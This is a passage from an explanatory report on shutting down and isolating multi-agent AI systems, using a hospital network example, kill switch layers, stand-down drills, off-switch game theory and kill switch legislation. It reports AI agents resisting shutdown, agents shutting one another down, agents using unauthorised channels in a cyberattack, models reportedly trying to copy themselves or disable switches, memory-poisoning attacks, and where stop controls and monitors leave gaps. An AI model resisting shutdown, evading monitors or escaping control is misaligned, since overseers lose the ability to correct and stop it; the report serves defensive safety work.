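Stopping an agent's messages doesn't remove what other agents have already stored from it. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) describes attacks that plant a harmless-looking memory in one task and cause damage when an agent retrieves it in a later one. An ordinary mistake can also persist in shared memory, where it can become what *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) calls "historical evidence" for other agents.

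AIRLOCK can block actions based on such a memory, but it doesn't repair the memory. In the smart-home test, the assistant already had a false schedule in its memory when a late alert arrived. Zhan and colleagues tried 11 strategies five times each, and the assistant gave no correct answers after the alert in any of the 55 runs. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that shared memory makes a group of agents much harder to return to an earlier state than a single agent.

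Tainted files can be hard to trace once copies leave the monitored system. If a nurse downloads a tainted stock list and uploads it under another name, the record may no longer connect it to the original error. Repairs can also complicate the record, because an agent that opens a tainted file to correct it becomes tainted itself. In the trial with coding assistants, the controller recalculated its response 23 times during the repair. Someone therefore needs to check the corrected file and clear it for use.

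Isolation also cannot undo actions that agents have already taken. In the smart-home test, a typical run had already sent seven wrong lamp commands by the time of the late alert, and another 13 were still preventable. Switching a lamp back is easy, but a supplier may already have shipped a wrong order. The hospital can at least use the record of tainted work to find which orders to check. The isolated buying agent can no longer contact the suppliers, so a pharmacist or another agent must have the authority and login details to cancel the wrong orders.

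## Kill switches and what they leave running

Selective isolation depends on knowing which agents used a faulty output. If the record of this is out of date, or nobody can tell where the fault started, operators may have to stop every agent. A kill switch halts an agent or a whole system of agents on command, whatever task is under way. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that there is no single button for this, because advanced AI systems run across many computers. Companies are building several layers of defence instead.

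### Five places to stop an agent

An agent needs a running program, login details, a network connection, a language model and hardware. Operators can stop it by taking away any of these, but what keeps running depends on which one they take away. The times in the table are rough estimates for the hospital network.

| What the operators cut | Time to take effect | Who controls it | What can continue |
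|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's process | Seconds | Whoever runs the agent software | Sub-agents, scheduled jobs, requests already sent |
| Its credentials | Seconds to an hour | The hospital or the service that issued them | Any work that needs no login |
| Its network access | Seconds | The hospital's network staff | Work on the same computer |
| The model service | Seconds | The provider, or the hospital through its account | Commands and scripts already running |
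| The hardware | Seconds for a known server, hours for an unknown one | The owner of the data centre | Copies on other machines |

The delay between ordering a stop and the agent actually stopping is hardest to predict when the stop relies on revoking credentials. Many systems give an agent a temporary pass and don't check with the issuer each time the agent uses it. If the pass lasts an hour, a hospital's buying agent can keep ordering from a supplier for up to an hour after the hospital closes the agent's account. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that combines two layers. According to Axios, it can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft claims that the stop command works even if the agent tries to evade it.

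Cutting off the model stops an agent from planning its next step, but it doesn't stop a script that the agent wrote a minute earlier and that now runs without the model. The hospital can usually cut off its own agents' access to the model by closing its account with the provider. It can't do the same for a supplier's agents, which use the supplier's account. According to an opinion article in Gulf News, a provider's controls also don't reach copies of a model that others run independently.

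Switching off hardware is a less certain way to stop an agent than it seems, because engineers deliberately build systems to survive the loss of a machine. *Can't we just unplug it?* notes that they even plan for someone pulling out the power supply. If the hospitals' software automatically moves agents to another server when one fails, the agents will keep running after a server is switched off. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would need a valid licence to operate. The licence issuer could then stop the chips wherever they were, but countries would have to agree to build this control into all the most advanced chips. Stopping the chips would also stop every other service running on them.

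The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) covered several of these layers in interim advice on 20 August 2026. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* quotes its advice that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" immediately. The NCSC warns that this may take more than ending the agent's process, and recommends controls that quickly restrict network access and cut communication between agents and the model. It also advises giving credentials the shortest workable lifetime and making a named person or group responsible for each agent's activity.

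Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* adds that the agency advises running the agents, the model service and the supporting infrastructure separately where possible. Operators can then cut off the model without losing the logs they need to find out what happened. The strictest of the NCSC's four levels of network restriction allows no outside connection and uses a model on the organisation's own computers. A hospital at this level would control all five layers, but its agents could no longer order from suppliers.

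### Three categories of stop

The international standard IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. They carry over to agents if "power" is taken to mean the ability to act.

| Category | Machine | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut the power immediately | End the process and revoke its logins at once |
| 1 | Stop in a controlled way, then cut the power | Finish or reverse the current step, hand over, then end the process and revoke its logins |
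| 2 | Stop in a controlled way and keep the power on | Pause all actions but keep the agent's memory and its access to records |

Braking a machine with its motor before cutting the power can stop it sooner than cutting the power immediately, because a heavy spindle may otherwise coast for a long time. For an emergency stop, the standard allows only categories 0 and 1, both of which end with the power off, because a machine that keeps its power could start moving again.

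Suppose the hospitals' 20 buying agents sometimes switch suppliers by cancelling one order and then placing another, and each agent spends 5% of its time between the two steps. A category 0 stop would, on average, interrupt one agent between the steps and leave its hospital with no order. The chance of interrupting at least one is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. A category 1 stop that gives agents 30 seconds to finish would avoid this, but a faulty agent that places a wrong order every ten seconds would place three more in that time.

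The hospitals can avoid most of this trade-off if a separate program finishes or reverses the half-done step. The agent then immediately loses its ability to act, as in category 0, and the transaction still ends in an orderly way. A category 2 stop is useful for investigating a fault, because staff can still inspect the agent's memory. It is a poor choice if an attacker controls the agent, because the agent would keep its access to patient records.

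Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, explain why the first category can be dangerous. If "shutdown" means that a system no longer controls anything, shutting down the system that flies an aircraft could kill everyone on board. They therefore treat shutdown as a special case of a handoff, in which people or other systems safely take control. On this view, a safe stop leaves a situation that a human controller can manage. The hospitals' stop for dispensing medicines is a handoff of this kind, because pharmacists take over new prescriptions.

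### Sub-agents that keep going

Stopping an orchestrator doesn't necessarily stop the agents it started. Its sub-agents may eventually go idle without new tasks, but they will first finish their current tasks, and some may start sub-agents of their own. A recursive shutdown stops an agent, everything it started, everything those agents started, and so on.

In the simplest kill switch, each agent passes the stop order to the agents below it. Suppose an orchestrator has ten sub-agents, each with ten of its own, making 111 agents in all. If one of the first ten ignores the order, the ten below it never receive it, so 11 agents keep running. If the operators instead keep a list of every agent somewhere the agents don't control, and send the order to each one directly, only the agent that ignores it keeps running, and the operators can stop that one by ending its process.

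The list must also be complete. If the orchestrator starts a sub-agent every 30 seconds and the operators take two minutes to work through the list, four new agents will be missing from it. Software that automatically restarts failed agents can also restart those that were stopped deliberately. Operators should therefore block new agents and automatic restarts before they stop anything. Critch and Krueger describe the extreme case, in which a simple power-down procedure fails because a powerful system has already built and started copies of itself.

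Permissions that expire unless someone renews them can stop agents that are missing from the list. Suppose every agent needs a pass that lasts five minutes, and a central service renews it. If the operators stop the renewals, all 1,000 agents lose their access within five minutes, including any that nobody can find or contact. This works only if the stock, bed and ordering systems refuse expired passes.

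Short passes also create a new common cause of failure. If the renewal service breaks down for six minutes, all 1,000 agents stop even though none is faulty. Passes that last an hour would outlast most breakdowns but could leave a faulty agent active for an hour. The hospitals might use five-minute passes for placing orders and hour-long ones for reading stock records, since an agent that can only read does less harm.

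Like isolation, a stop doesn't undo what an agent has already done. Gulf News gives the example of an agent that passes a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, so someone has to check whether it is pending, complete or still possible to stop. If the hospitals send 600 orders an hour and suppliers take 15 minutes to process each one, about 150 orders are in progress at any moment, and they will all go ahead after a stop unless someone recalls them.

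### Safe for one hospital, unsafe for all

Critch and Krueger also warn that a handoff that works for one system may not work for many. Returning control of a self-driving car to its driver involves one system and one person. If an automated air traffic control system shuts down, several human controllers receive the traffic at once and have to coordinate.

The hospitals have a similar problem. Suppose each hospital needs two extra pharmacists when its medicine agents stop, and the network of 20 hospitals shares a reserve of 12. Each hospital tests its own stop, borrows two pharmacists and finds that everything works. But stopping the agents at all 20 hospitals at once would require 40 pharmacists, and the reserve can cover only six hospitals. The tests miss this shortage because the other 19 hospitals are running normally during each one.

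Stopping only some agents can be worse than stopping all or none of them. Suppose a hospital has 40 free beds and admits ten patients and discharges ten every hour. One agent assigns incoming patients to beds, and another marks beds as free when patients leave. If operators stop only the second agent, the first will have no beds left to assign after four hours, although 40 are empty, because nobody is updating the records it relies on. If both agents keep running, the number of free beds stays at 40. If both stop, staff know that they have to keep track of beds themselves.

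OpenAI's status page describes a disruption that may have come from stopping only part of a system. A protective circuit breaker paused some scheduling operations while other systems carried on. Automated systems that allocate computing capacity to models then interacted in a way that caused errors for about half an hour. Operators can reduce this risk by working out in advance which agents need one another's updates and stopping them together.

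### Stopping the hospital network

Suppose the operators decide to stop all 1,000 agents because false stock figures have spread to every hospital and the record can't keep up. The 12 reserve pharmacists can handle 30% of the orders that would normally need 40. That is enough if no more than 30% of orders are urgent and the rest can wait. A safe order of work would be:

1. Warn the staff at all 20 hospitals. Pharmacists take over urgent orders, and a simple program without a language model continues repeat prescriptions that a pharmacist has already approved.
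2. Block new agents, automatic restarts, scheduled tasks and messages between hospitals.
3. Withdraw the agents' permission to order medicines, assign beds and change rotas, but let them keep reading records.
4. Give a supervising program two minutes to complete or reverse half-finished transactions.
5. End the orchestrators and then the sub-agents, using the list kept outside the agents' control. Revoke their logins and cut off the model service.
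6. Check the logs of the suppliers, the network and the model service for any remaining activity.
7. Contact suppliers about the orders in progress and recall the wrong ones.

Step 3 is a category 2 stop, and step 5 turns it into a category 1 stop. Step 6 uses outside records because an agent's own report that it has stopped is weak evidence. As Gulf News points out, a problem can look over on a quiet dashboard while connected services are still working through earlier instructions.

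The first three steps don't always belong in this order. If urgent orders can safely wait ten minutes, the operators can withdraw the agents' permissions immediately and then bring in the pharmacists within that time. That would prevent many wrong orders if the fault is spreading quickly. In an intensive care unit where a medicine can't be ten minutes late, the pharmacist has to be in place before the operators withdraw permissions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists this kind of dependence on AI services as one reason a simple off switch may not be enough.

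### Restarting from a known state

Under the machine-safety standard, resetting an emergency stop must not restart the machine until someone gives a separate command. The same rule would suit the hospitals, since the condition that led to the stop may still be there. Gulf News recommends agreeing in advance who may approve a restart, because technical staff know how to disconnect a system while other staff know what an interruption affects.

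The agents need to restart from data that the fault has not corrupted. Suppose the first false stock figure appeared at 9:00, the operators stopped the network at 9:30, and the last saved copy of the agents' memory dates from 8:00. Restoring that copy removes the false figure, but it also removes the record of every genuine order from the last 90 minutes, so the agents may place those orders again. Staff therefore have to add the missing orders from the suppliers' records and correct the stock figures by counting what is on the shelves. If checking each of the 150 orders in progress takes five minutes, five people will need two and a half hours for the orders alone.

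The hospitals can then restart their agents in stages, as they would introduce an update. One hospital's agents start first and only propose orders, which a pharmacist compares with what the ward needs. If the proposals are sound, the agents regain permission to order, and a few more hospitals follow. The reserve pharmacists also return to their usual work a few at a time, so enough remain available if the first hospital has to stop its agents again.

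### Stand-down drills

A written shutdown plan doesn't show that the shutdown works. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells its agents to stop and then checks that they have stopped all activity and lost all access to its systems. Organisations would withhold system access from agents until they were sure that the agents would obey. The drill has to include teams of agents, because testing agents one at a time can miss what several can do together.

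In July 2026, for example, another agent took over coordination of OpenAI's message board when the founder ran low on computing budget. A drill that stopped only the founder would have shown only that one agent could stop. In the hospitals, a team drill could show whether the sub-agents keep ordering after their orchestrator stops, or whether another program restarts the orchestrator. The observers should watch for at least as long as the longest-lasting pass is valid, since an agent might try again just before its pass expires.

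Even if 20 drills all succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. The hospitals would need about 300 drills without a failure to show that the rate was below 1%. They could run most of these on a copy of the network, where a failure would not affect patients, and a few on the live system during office hours, when more staff are available.

Drills can also measure how long a stop takes, from the first sign of trouble to the last action. After the July incident, OpenAI limited part of this time by requiring staff to pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Half an hour would be too slow for the fault in the earlier example, which doubled every two minutes and would reach all 1,000 hospital agents in about 20 minutes. It would have been fast enough for the attack on Hugging Face if OpenAI is right that its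 new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

In June, OpenAI staff looked into an alert and advised that the run did not need to stop. The new rule also calls for a pause when staff are unsure, though they can still let the activity continue if they wrongly conclude that an alert is false. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI has told two members of Congress that it is building automated shutdown. Automated shutdown would remove the half-hour wait but carry the same risk of false alarms as automatic isolation.

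A stop can't begin until someone or something notices the problem. In July 2026, monitoring at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network, and staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Monitoring is much less reliable when an agent's actions look normal. According to Axios, Anthropic tested its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. It missed 20 of the attacks on all ten tries and caught only eight on all ten. Constant monitoring is also expensive. OpenAI estimates that its own adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers (eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*).

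### When willing agents become unwilling together

Agents are easier to stop if they don't resist. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down, and experiments have found that language-model agents sometimes resist shutdown to finish a task. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that concluding from such concerns that an existential catastrophe could follow requires substantial further assumptions and evidence, and that some proposed technical solutions greatly reduce a model's performance. Even if he is right, the hospitals need a reliable stop because a failed one could harm patients.

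*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) shows why an agent might let a person switch it off. In its model, the agent can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person to approve or refuse the action. If the agent is unsure whether the action is good for the person, it has a reason to wait, because the person can prevent a mistake. But people also make mistakes, so an agent that is confident enough will expect to do better by deciding for itself.

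Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, worked out where the boundary lies. Suppose the agent expects the action to be worth $\mu$, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and $\beta$ measures how error-prone the person is. If the agent's uncertainty follows a normal distribution, it is willing to wait when

$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

With $\sigma = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, the agent waits if $\mu$ is between $-0.5$ and $0.5$. It acts without asking above that range and switches itself off below it. A person with $\beta = 1$ approves an action worth 1 only 73% of the time, so an agent that asks would be blocked from taking that action 27% of the time.

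They then asked whether two agents that would each wait when acting alone would also wait when acting together. In their example, one manager oversees two agents that each control an advertising campaign. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth $-0.48$. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the result is 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's. The table gives the first agent's expected payoff.

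| First agent's choice | Second agent scraps its campaign | Second agent waits | Second agent launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch without asking | 0.48 | 0.41 | −0.10 |
| Wait for the manager | **0.49** | 0.39 | −0.18 |
| Scrap the campaign | 0 | 0.01 | −0.48 |

If the second agent scraps its campaign, the first does best by waiting, so it counts as corrigible on its own. If the second agent waits or launches, the first does better by launching, because it expects the other campaign to lose money and, if it waited, the manager could choose to run only that one. The second agent likewise prefers to launch if the first does. Both launching is the only pure Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of definite choices from which neither agent would gain by changing alone.

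The general rule depends on what an agent's action adds to the other's. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the values of the two actions alone and $f(u_1, u_2)$ is their value together, the first agent's contribution when the second acts is

$$z = f(u_1, u_2) - u_2.$$

The agent waits if $z$ meets the same condition as a single action. When the values simply add up, $z$ equals $u_1$, so an agent that would wait alone also waits when other agents are present. Agrawal and colleagues show that this holds for any number of agents. In the advertising example, $z$ is $0.4(u_1 - u_2)$. Its variance is 0.32, which makes the limit 0.16. Its mean is 0.384, well above that limit, so the first agent does not ask.

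The example still works when neither agent is close to acting alone. By the same formula, both launching is an equilibrium whenever each agent values its own campaign at some amount above 0.3 and the other's at minus that amount, although both waiting may then be an equilibrium too. A small interaction can also be enough to make an agent act without asking. If the two actions are worth 0.15 more together than separately, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own action will treat it as worth 0.55. This could happen with two hospital buying agents that get a discount for ordering together.

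In an example from an earlier version of the paper, an AI system acts because it expects another to act. Two countries' systems detect the same cyber threat, and each can act at once or wait for its government. Each country gets 6 if both systems wait and 3 if both act. If only one system waits, its country gets 2, so a system that expects the other to act does better by acting too. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria. Agrawal and colleagues present the example as an aid to intuition, since it falls outside their formal model. Communication might help here because both countries prefer that both systems wait, whereas the advertising agents disagree about which campaign is good.

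The formal result depends on strong assumptions. Two agents choose at the same moment and can't communicate, one person oversees both, and each agent knows what the other believes. Their beliefs also stay fixed, while real agents might learn from one another. Agrawal and colleagues say they found the same failure with many other ways of combining the two values, but they left those results for a longer version of the paper. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) studies simpler cases and finds that a defending agent is typically more likely to ask a person when it is less sure which game it is playing. Nobody has shown that language models weigh their options as these calculations require.

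The model also assumes that an agent can override the off switch, which in the example means launching without asking. If the hospitals control the permission to place orders through a system outside the agents, an agent can't order without approval even if it would prefer to. The result is therefore a reason to test agents together and to rely on controls they can't bypass, but it is weaker evidence about how often real agents would refuse to stop.

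### Agents that stop one another

In the Anthropic experiment mentioned earlier, Claude agents with conflicting goals tried to shut one another down while working on the same software. To the agent being stopped, this can look much like a recursive shutdown by an orchestrator. The difference is whether the agent giving the order has the authority to do so.

Training alone may not teach agents to tell the two apart. Anderson warns that pressure to withstand exploitation by other agents could make an agent hold more firmly to its current goal and become less corrigible. But an agent that obeys every stop message is easy to sabotage. The hospitals can send stop orders to the supervising software instead, which checks who sent them and then ends the process, so the agents don't have to make this judgement.

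They still have to decide how much of the network each sender may stop. If any of the 1,000 agents could halt the whole network, and each did so by mistake once in ten years, the network would stop about twice a week. Instead, an orchestrator could be allowed to stop only the agents below it, and the duty manager only the agents at one hospital. Stopping the agents at all 20 hospitals could require two people, as long as the second can be reached within the few minutes available in a fast cascade. Any agent could still ask a person to stop another, so a healthy agent could report a faulty one without every agent having the power to shut down others.

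## Who may order a shutdown

A hospital can end its own agents' processes, but not a supplier's. If the supplier's agent sends a false stock figure, the hospital can block its messages and ask the supplier to act. Whether anyone can compel the supplier depends on the rules the two organisations share. Lawmakers are also considering whether officials should be able to order a developer to stop the underlying model, which would stop every agent that relies on it.

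### Three settings

Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. They call them singular governance (one organisation), federated governance (agreed rules and shared infrastructure, such as a marketplace or an identity registry) and open environments (no common authority). The table applies these settings to the four kinds of control.

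| Control | One organisation governs all agents | Several organisations share rules | Nobody governs the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staggered updates | It sets one schedule | Members stage their own updates, and the agreement can require joint tests | Each organisation stages its own |
| Limits on size and connection | It caps agents, links and message rates | The shared platform can enforce quotas | Each organisation limits its own agents and what outsiders may send them |
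| Disconnection | It can cut any link | Members cut their own links, and the platform can suspend an agent or pause all traffic | Each organisation can cut only its own links |
| Stopping agents | It can stop them all | Members stop their own agents, and the platform can only shut agents out | Each organisation can stop only its own |

An organisation can leave the first setting without noticing. If a customer sends an agent to its help desk built for people, the system includes an agent that the organisation doesn't govern.

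In the second setting, shutting an agent out of a shared platform can be nearly as good as stopping it. The operator of the AI Village banned the agent that had invented the contact list after it had spread false information for months. But a ban works only on the operator's own platform, and it doesn't undo agreements already made. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a manager lowers a buying agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit, and the company has to use the marketplace's dispute process. A waiting period before deals become final would have given the manager time to cancel.

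In the third setting, a fault can spread through a public registry of tools that agents at many organisations use. Reid and colleagues conclude that no single operator could halt such a cascade. Several operators would have to coordinate, but no standards body has brought them together to plan this, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted everyone's service. It may also be unclear whom to contact. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents.

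### Why firms spend too little on protection

Suppose one hospital's agents have a 2% chance each year of starting a cascade that costs each of the 20 hospitals $1 million. Faster isolation would remove that risk for $100,000 a year. The hospital would save only $20,000 a year on average, so it has no financial reason to pay, although the other 19 would save $380,000 between them. If all 20 hospitals had the same risk and all bought the protection, each would pay $100,000 and save $400,000. Each would be even better off financially if the other 19 paid and it didn't.

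Reid and colleagues argue that when agents draw on a shared resource, an organisation that restrains its own agents soon loses out to those that don't, so the shared rules have to enforce restraint. Shutdown creates a similar conflict because a developer that stops its model loses revenue immediately, while much of the harm it prevents would have fallen on others.

Liability can return some of that cost to the developer. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. However, a lawsuit comes after the harm and needs an identifiable defendant.

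### What the laws and bills require

The Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the US House of Representatives on 23 July. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September. The order asked state agencies for recommendations on requiring a kill switch, which they delivered in November, but it doesn't require one itself. The European Union already has two relevant sets of rules, the AI Act of 2024 and a 2017 regulation on algorithmic trading.

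| Text | Who must be able to stop what | Who decides to stop | How it is tested | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Kill Switch Act | Large providers must be able to stop a model, end user access or suspend accounts | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after an incident | Audit after an order | Bill introduced in July |
| California recommendations | Large developers must be able to shut down their models | State officials, in an emergency | Developers demonstrate it | Governor seeking legislation |
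| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Makers of high-risk systems must let users' staff stop them safely | The person overseeing the system | Assessment before sale | Adopted, but applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Makers of the most powerful general models must reduce systemic risks, with no explicit stop duty | The Commission can request a withdrawal under Article 93 | Model evaluations, including simulated attacks | Applies since August 2025 |
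| EU trading regulation | Trading firms must be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders | The firm's own staff | Yearly self-assessment with stress tests | Applies since 2018 |

The American bill covers fewer AI systems than its name suggests. A system falls under it only if its development used computing power worth more than $100 million and its provider offers it to others, for example through a hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. On a narrow reading, a model released this year wouldn't qualify, because it earned nothing last year. A model that its developer uses only internally wouldn't qualify either. Homeland Security would have to update these definitions every year and could close such gaps.

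According to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), lawmakers cited the attack on Hugging Face in support of the bill. But it isn't clear that the bill would have covered that attack, because the main model was an internal prototype and the bill excludes incidents during structured testing. A lawyer could argue that the attack was no longer part of the test once the agents had broken into another company, but the model's status as a prototype would still be a problem.

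A summary from the Office of Congressman Ted W. Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a power to stop systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill itself allows this only after an incident has occurred. Some of the listed incidents involve at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, but others, such as a model interfering with an order to shut it down or hiding its actions from a monitor, need not involve any harm.

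The bill doesn't require regular tests of the switch. Officials would check only whether a provider had obeyed an order, and a technical defect wouldn't count as a violation if the provider fixed it within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, that exception could excuse a switch that failed in an emergency. A provider could be fined up to $20 million a day for ignoring an order, but a company that earned $10 billion a year from a model would take in about $27 million a day. The fine alone might not be enough to make it comply, though the government could also go to court.

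If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

California has gone further on testing. The executive order raised the possibility of an independent organisation continuously checking that the switch works, and the November recommendations would require developers to demonstrate that they can shut down their models and would introduce licensed auditors. A METR employee told a state Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to CalMatters. The panel therefore suggested that the state might assign auditors instead of letting companies choose them. The state has until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for these organisations, so a law passed sooner might take effect before anyone is licensed to test a switch.

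In 2024 Newsom vetoed a bill that would have imposed a similar duty, requiring the largest developers to build a kill switch (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In late November 2026 he wanted lawmakers to pass a new bill within 30 days, before he left office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

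Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the people who oversee a particular system in use, such as software that sorts emergency patients, must be able to bring it to a halt "in a safe state". Simply cutting it off therefore isn't always enough. The article applies only to systems that the law classes as high-risk, which might not include an agent that reorders medicines.

The trading regulation is the most concrete of these texts. A firm must be able to cancel any or all of its waiting orders at every exchange it uses, and must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Its compliance staff must have access to the kill switch or be able to reach someone who does. As a backup, a separate regulation lets exchanges cancel a firm's orders if the firm is technically unable to do so.

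Trading firms have an easier task than AI developers because a waiting order is clearly defined and an exchange can delete it. The switch doesn't reverse completed trades, so it wouldn't have undone the millions of trades that Knight Capital's software had already made. Hospitals and suppliers could copy the most useful part of the rule by recording which agent and which person are responsible for each pending order and letting either side cancel it.

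### The case for a mandatory switch

The case for letting officials order a shutdown depends on four premises. Someone must notice the danger in time, the operator must be able to reach every copy of the system, stopping must do less harm than continuing, and officials must use the power properly. If each held in 80% of emergencies, independently of the others, all four would hold in only 41%. That could still justify requiring a switch, because keeping one ready is probably a far smaller burden than using it.

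A shutdown order can stop a failure only if someone notices the problem in time. The executive order refers to agents that worked undetected for months in some cases, and OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face only after the attack was over. Proposed reporting deadlines are also slow. The American bill would give providers 15 days to report an incident, and California's panel proposed 48 hours for critical ones. A fault that doubled every two minutes would reach all 1,000 hospital agents long before either deadline.

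Supporters can answer that a government order is meant for dangers that last for days or recur. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised channels since May, so an order in June could have prevented the July attack if officials had known. A developer that must maintain a switch can also use it without waiting for an order. This premise is plausible for slow or repeated dangers, but fast cascades need automatic controls inside the system.

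A shutdown order may fail if the operator can't reach every copy of a model. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* says that models may copy themselves across the internet, hide their motives or disable the switch, and that they have been caught trying all three. Reid and colleagues see no one who could enforce a shutdown once a population of agents was copying itself and finding its own computing power. Developers also can't switch off copies of openly released models that people have downloaded. The European Commission could ask a developer to withdraw such a model, but that wouldn't delete the downloaded copies.

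A shutdown order is still useful even if it cannot reach every agent. A hosted model runs on computers that the provider or its partners control, so one order can stop every agent that depends on the model running there. An agent that tries to escape may also fail. This argument does not hold for openly released models, because a switch that works only on the developer's own copies leaves the rest running. Requiring developers to be able to stop every copy would in effect ban open release, so any protection against these models has to come before release or from the people who run them.

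National borders also limit a law's reach. According to the executive order, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based in California. A state law there would therefore have unusual influence, but it would still leave out many developers.

Officials considering a shutdown have to weigh whether stopping does less harm than continuing. A hospital could lose its agents if the model they rely on is shut down over a danger unrelated to medicine. Both American proposals therefore allow measures short of a full shutdown. The bill would let officials order action proportionate to the incident, and it mentions slowing a model down or disabling one of its abilities. California's panel would limit officials to the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

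Suppose there is a probability $p$ that a model will help cause $10 billion of damage. A full shutdown would prevent 95% of the damage and cost users $200 million. Disabling only the dangerous ability would prevent 80% and cost $20 million. The net benefits, in millions of dollars, are

$$9{,}500p - 200 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 8{,}000p - 20.$$

At $p = 5\%$, the full shutdown is worth $275 million on average and the partial measure $380 million. The full shutdown is better only when $p$ exceeds 12%. The premise is therefore true in some emergencies but not others. An official would need rough estimates of all these numbers within hours. A partial measure also doesn't help if nobody knows which ability is dangerous.

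Officials could misuse the power to order a shutdown by stopping a company's model for political reasons or to help a competitor. The American bill leaves considerable room for this. One trigger is a model pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, and many ordinary malfunctions could fit that description. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the request would go to the same Secretary who gave the order, and five days of silence would count as a refusal. The order would remain in effect during the review, and the bill doesn't specify when it would end.

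As checks on this power, the bill would require the Secretary to consult two other senior officials and report to Congress, and the company could ask a federal appeals court to review the order. California's recommendations are stricter and would require compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would also take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it temporarily, and officials would have to lift it once the immediate danger had passed. The state's emergency office would then investigate every order.

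These safeguards reduce the risk of abuse more than the risk that officials never act. The disruption from a shutdown is visible within minutes, while it is hard to prove that the shutdown prevented a disaster. Officials might hesitate less if regular demonstrations showed them that the switch works and which services it would interrupt.

Someone could also steal control of the switch. In both American proposals, officials send an order and the company carries it out, so breaking into a government computer wouldn't by itself stop a model. An attacker might still stop one by forging an order, so companies have reason to confirm any order through a second channel.

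### Keeping services running

Even a justified shutdown can cause a common-cause failure, because every organisation that relies on the model loses it at once. TechRepublic notes that the American bill raises concerns about business continuity. Under the bill, Homeland Security would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and whether to require providers to be able to move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version of the model. A provider that received an order would have to notify users where practicable, but the bill sets no minimum notice period and doesn't require users to have a fallback.

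An earlier version of the same model is usually the easiest replacement, since the hospitals' instructions and tests were written for it. Switching to it works if the danger comes from a new ability, but not if both versions have the same weakness. A model from another company is less likely to be covered by the shutdown order, but the hospitals would have to test it in advance, because instructions that work well with one model may not work with another.

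A fallback provider can also be full when everyone needs it. Suppose one provider serves half of all demand and two others serve a quarter each, with room for 20% more than their normal load. If the first provider stops and its customers split equally between the other two, each receives twice its normal load and can serve only 60% of the requests. Without a reserved share of capacity, the hospitals' orders would compete with requests to draft emails. Hospitals therefore need either a contract that guarantees them capacity during an outage or a small model on their own computers that can handle the urgent work.

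They also need people who can do the work. In the earlier example, the reserve pharmacists could process 30% of the 600 orders an hour without agents. If the fallback model prepared the orders and checking one took half as long as processing it from scratch, the same pharmacists could handle 60%. The rest would have to wait, or go through unchecked if the medicine is low-risk.

Staff can lose these skills if agents do all the routine work. Reid and colleagues suggest keeping a proportion of decisions for people, partly for this reason. If pharmacists handled 5% of orders themselves, they would handle 30 an hour across the network, or one or two at each hospital. That would keep some pharmacists in practice but would not show whether they could manage a sudden surge.

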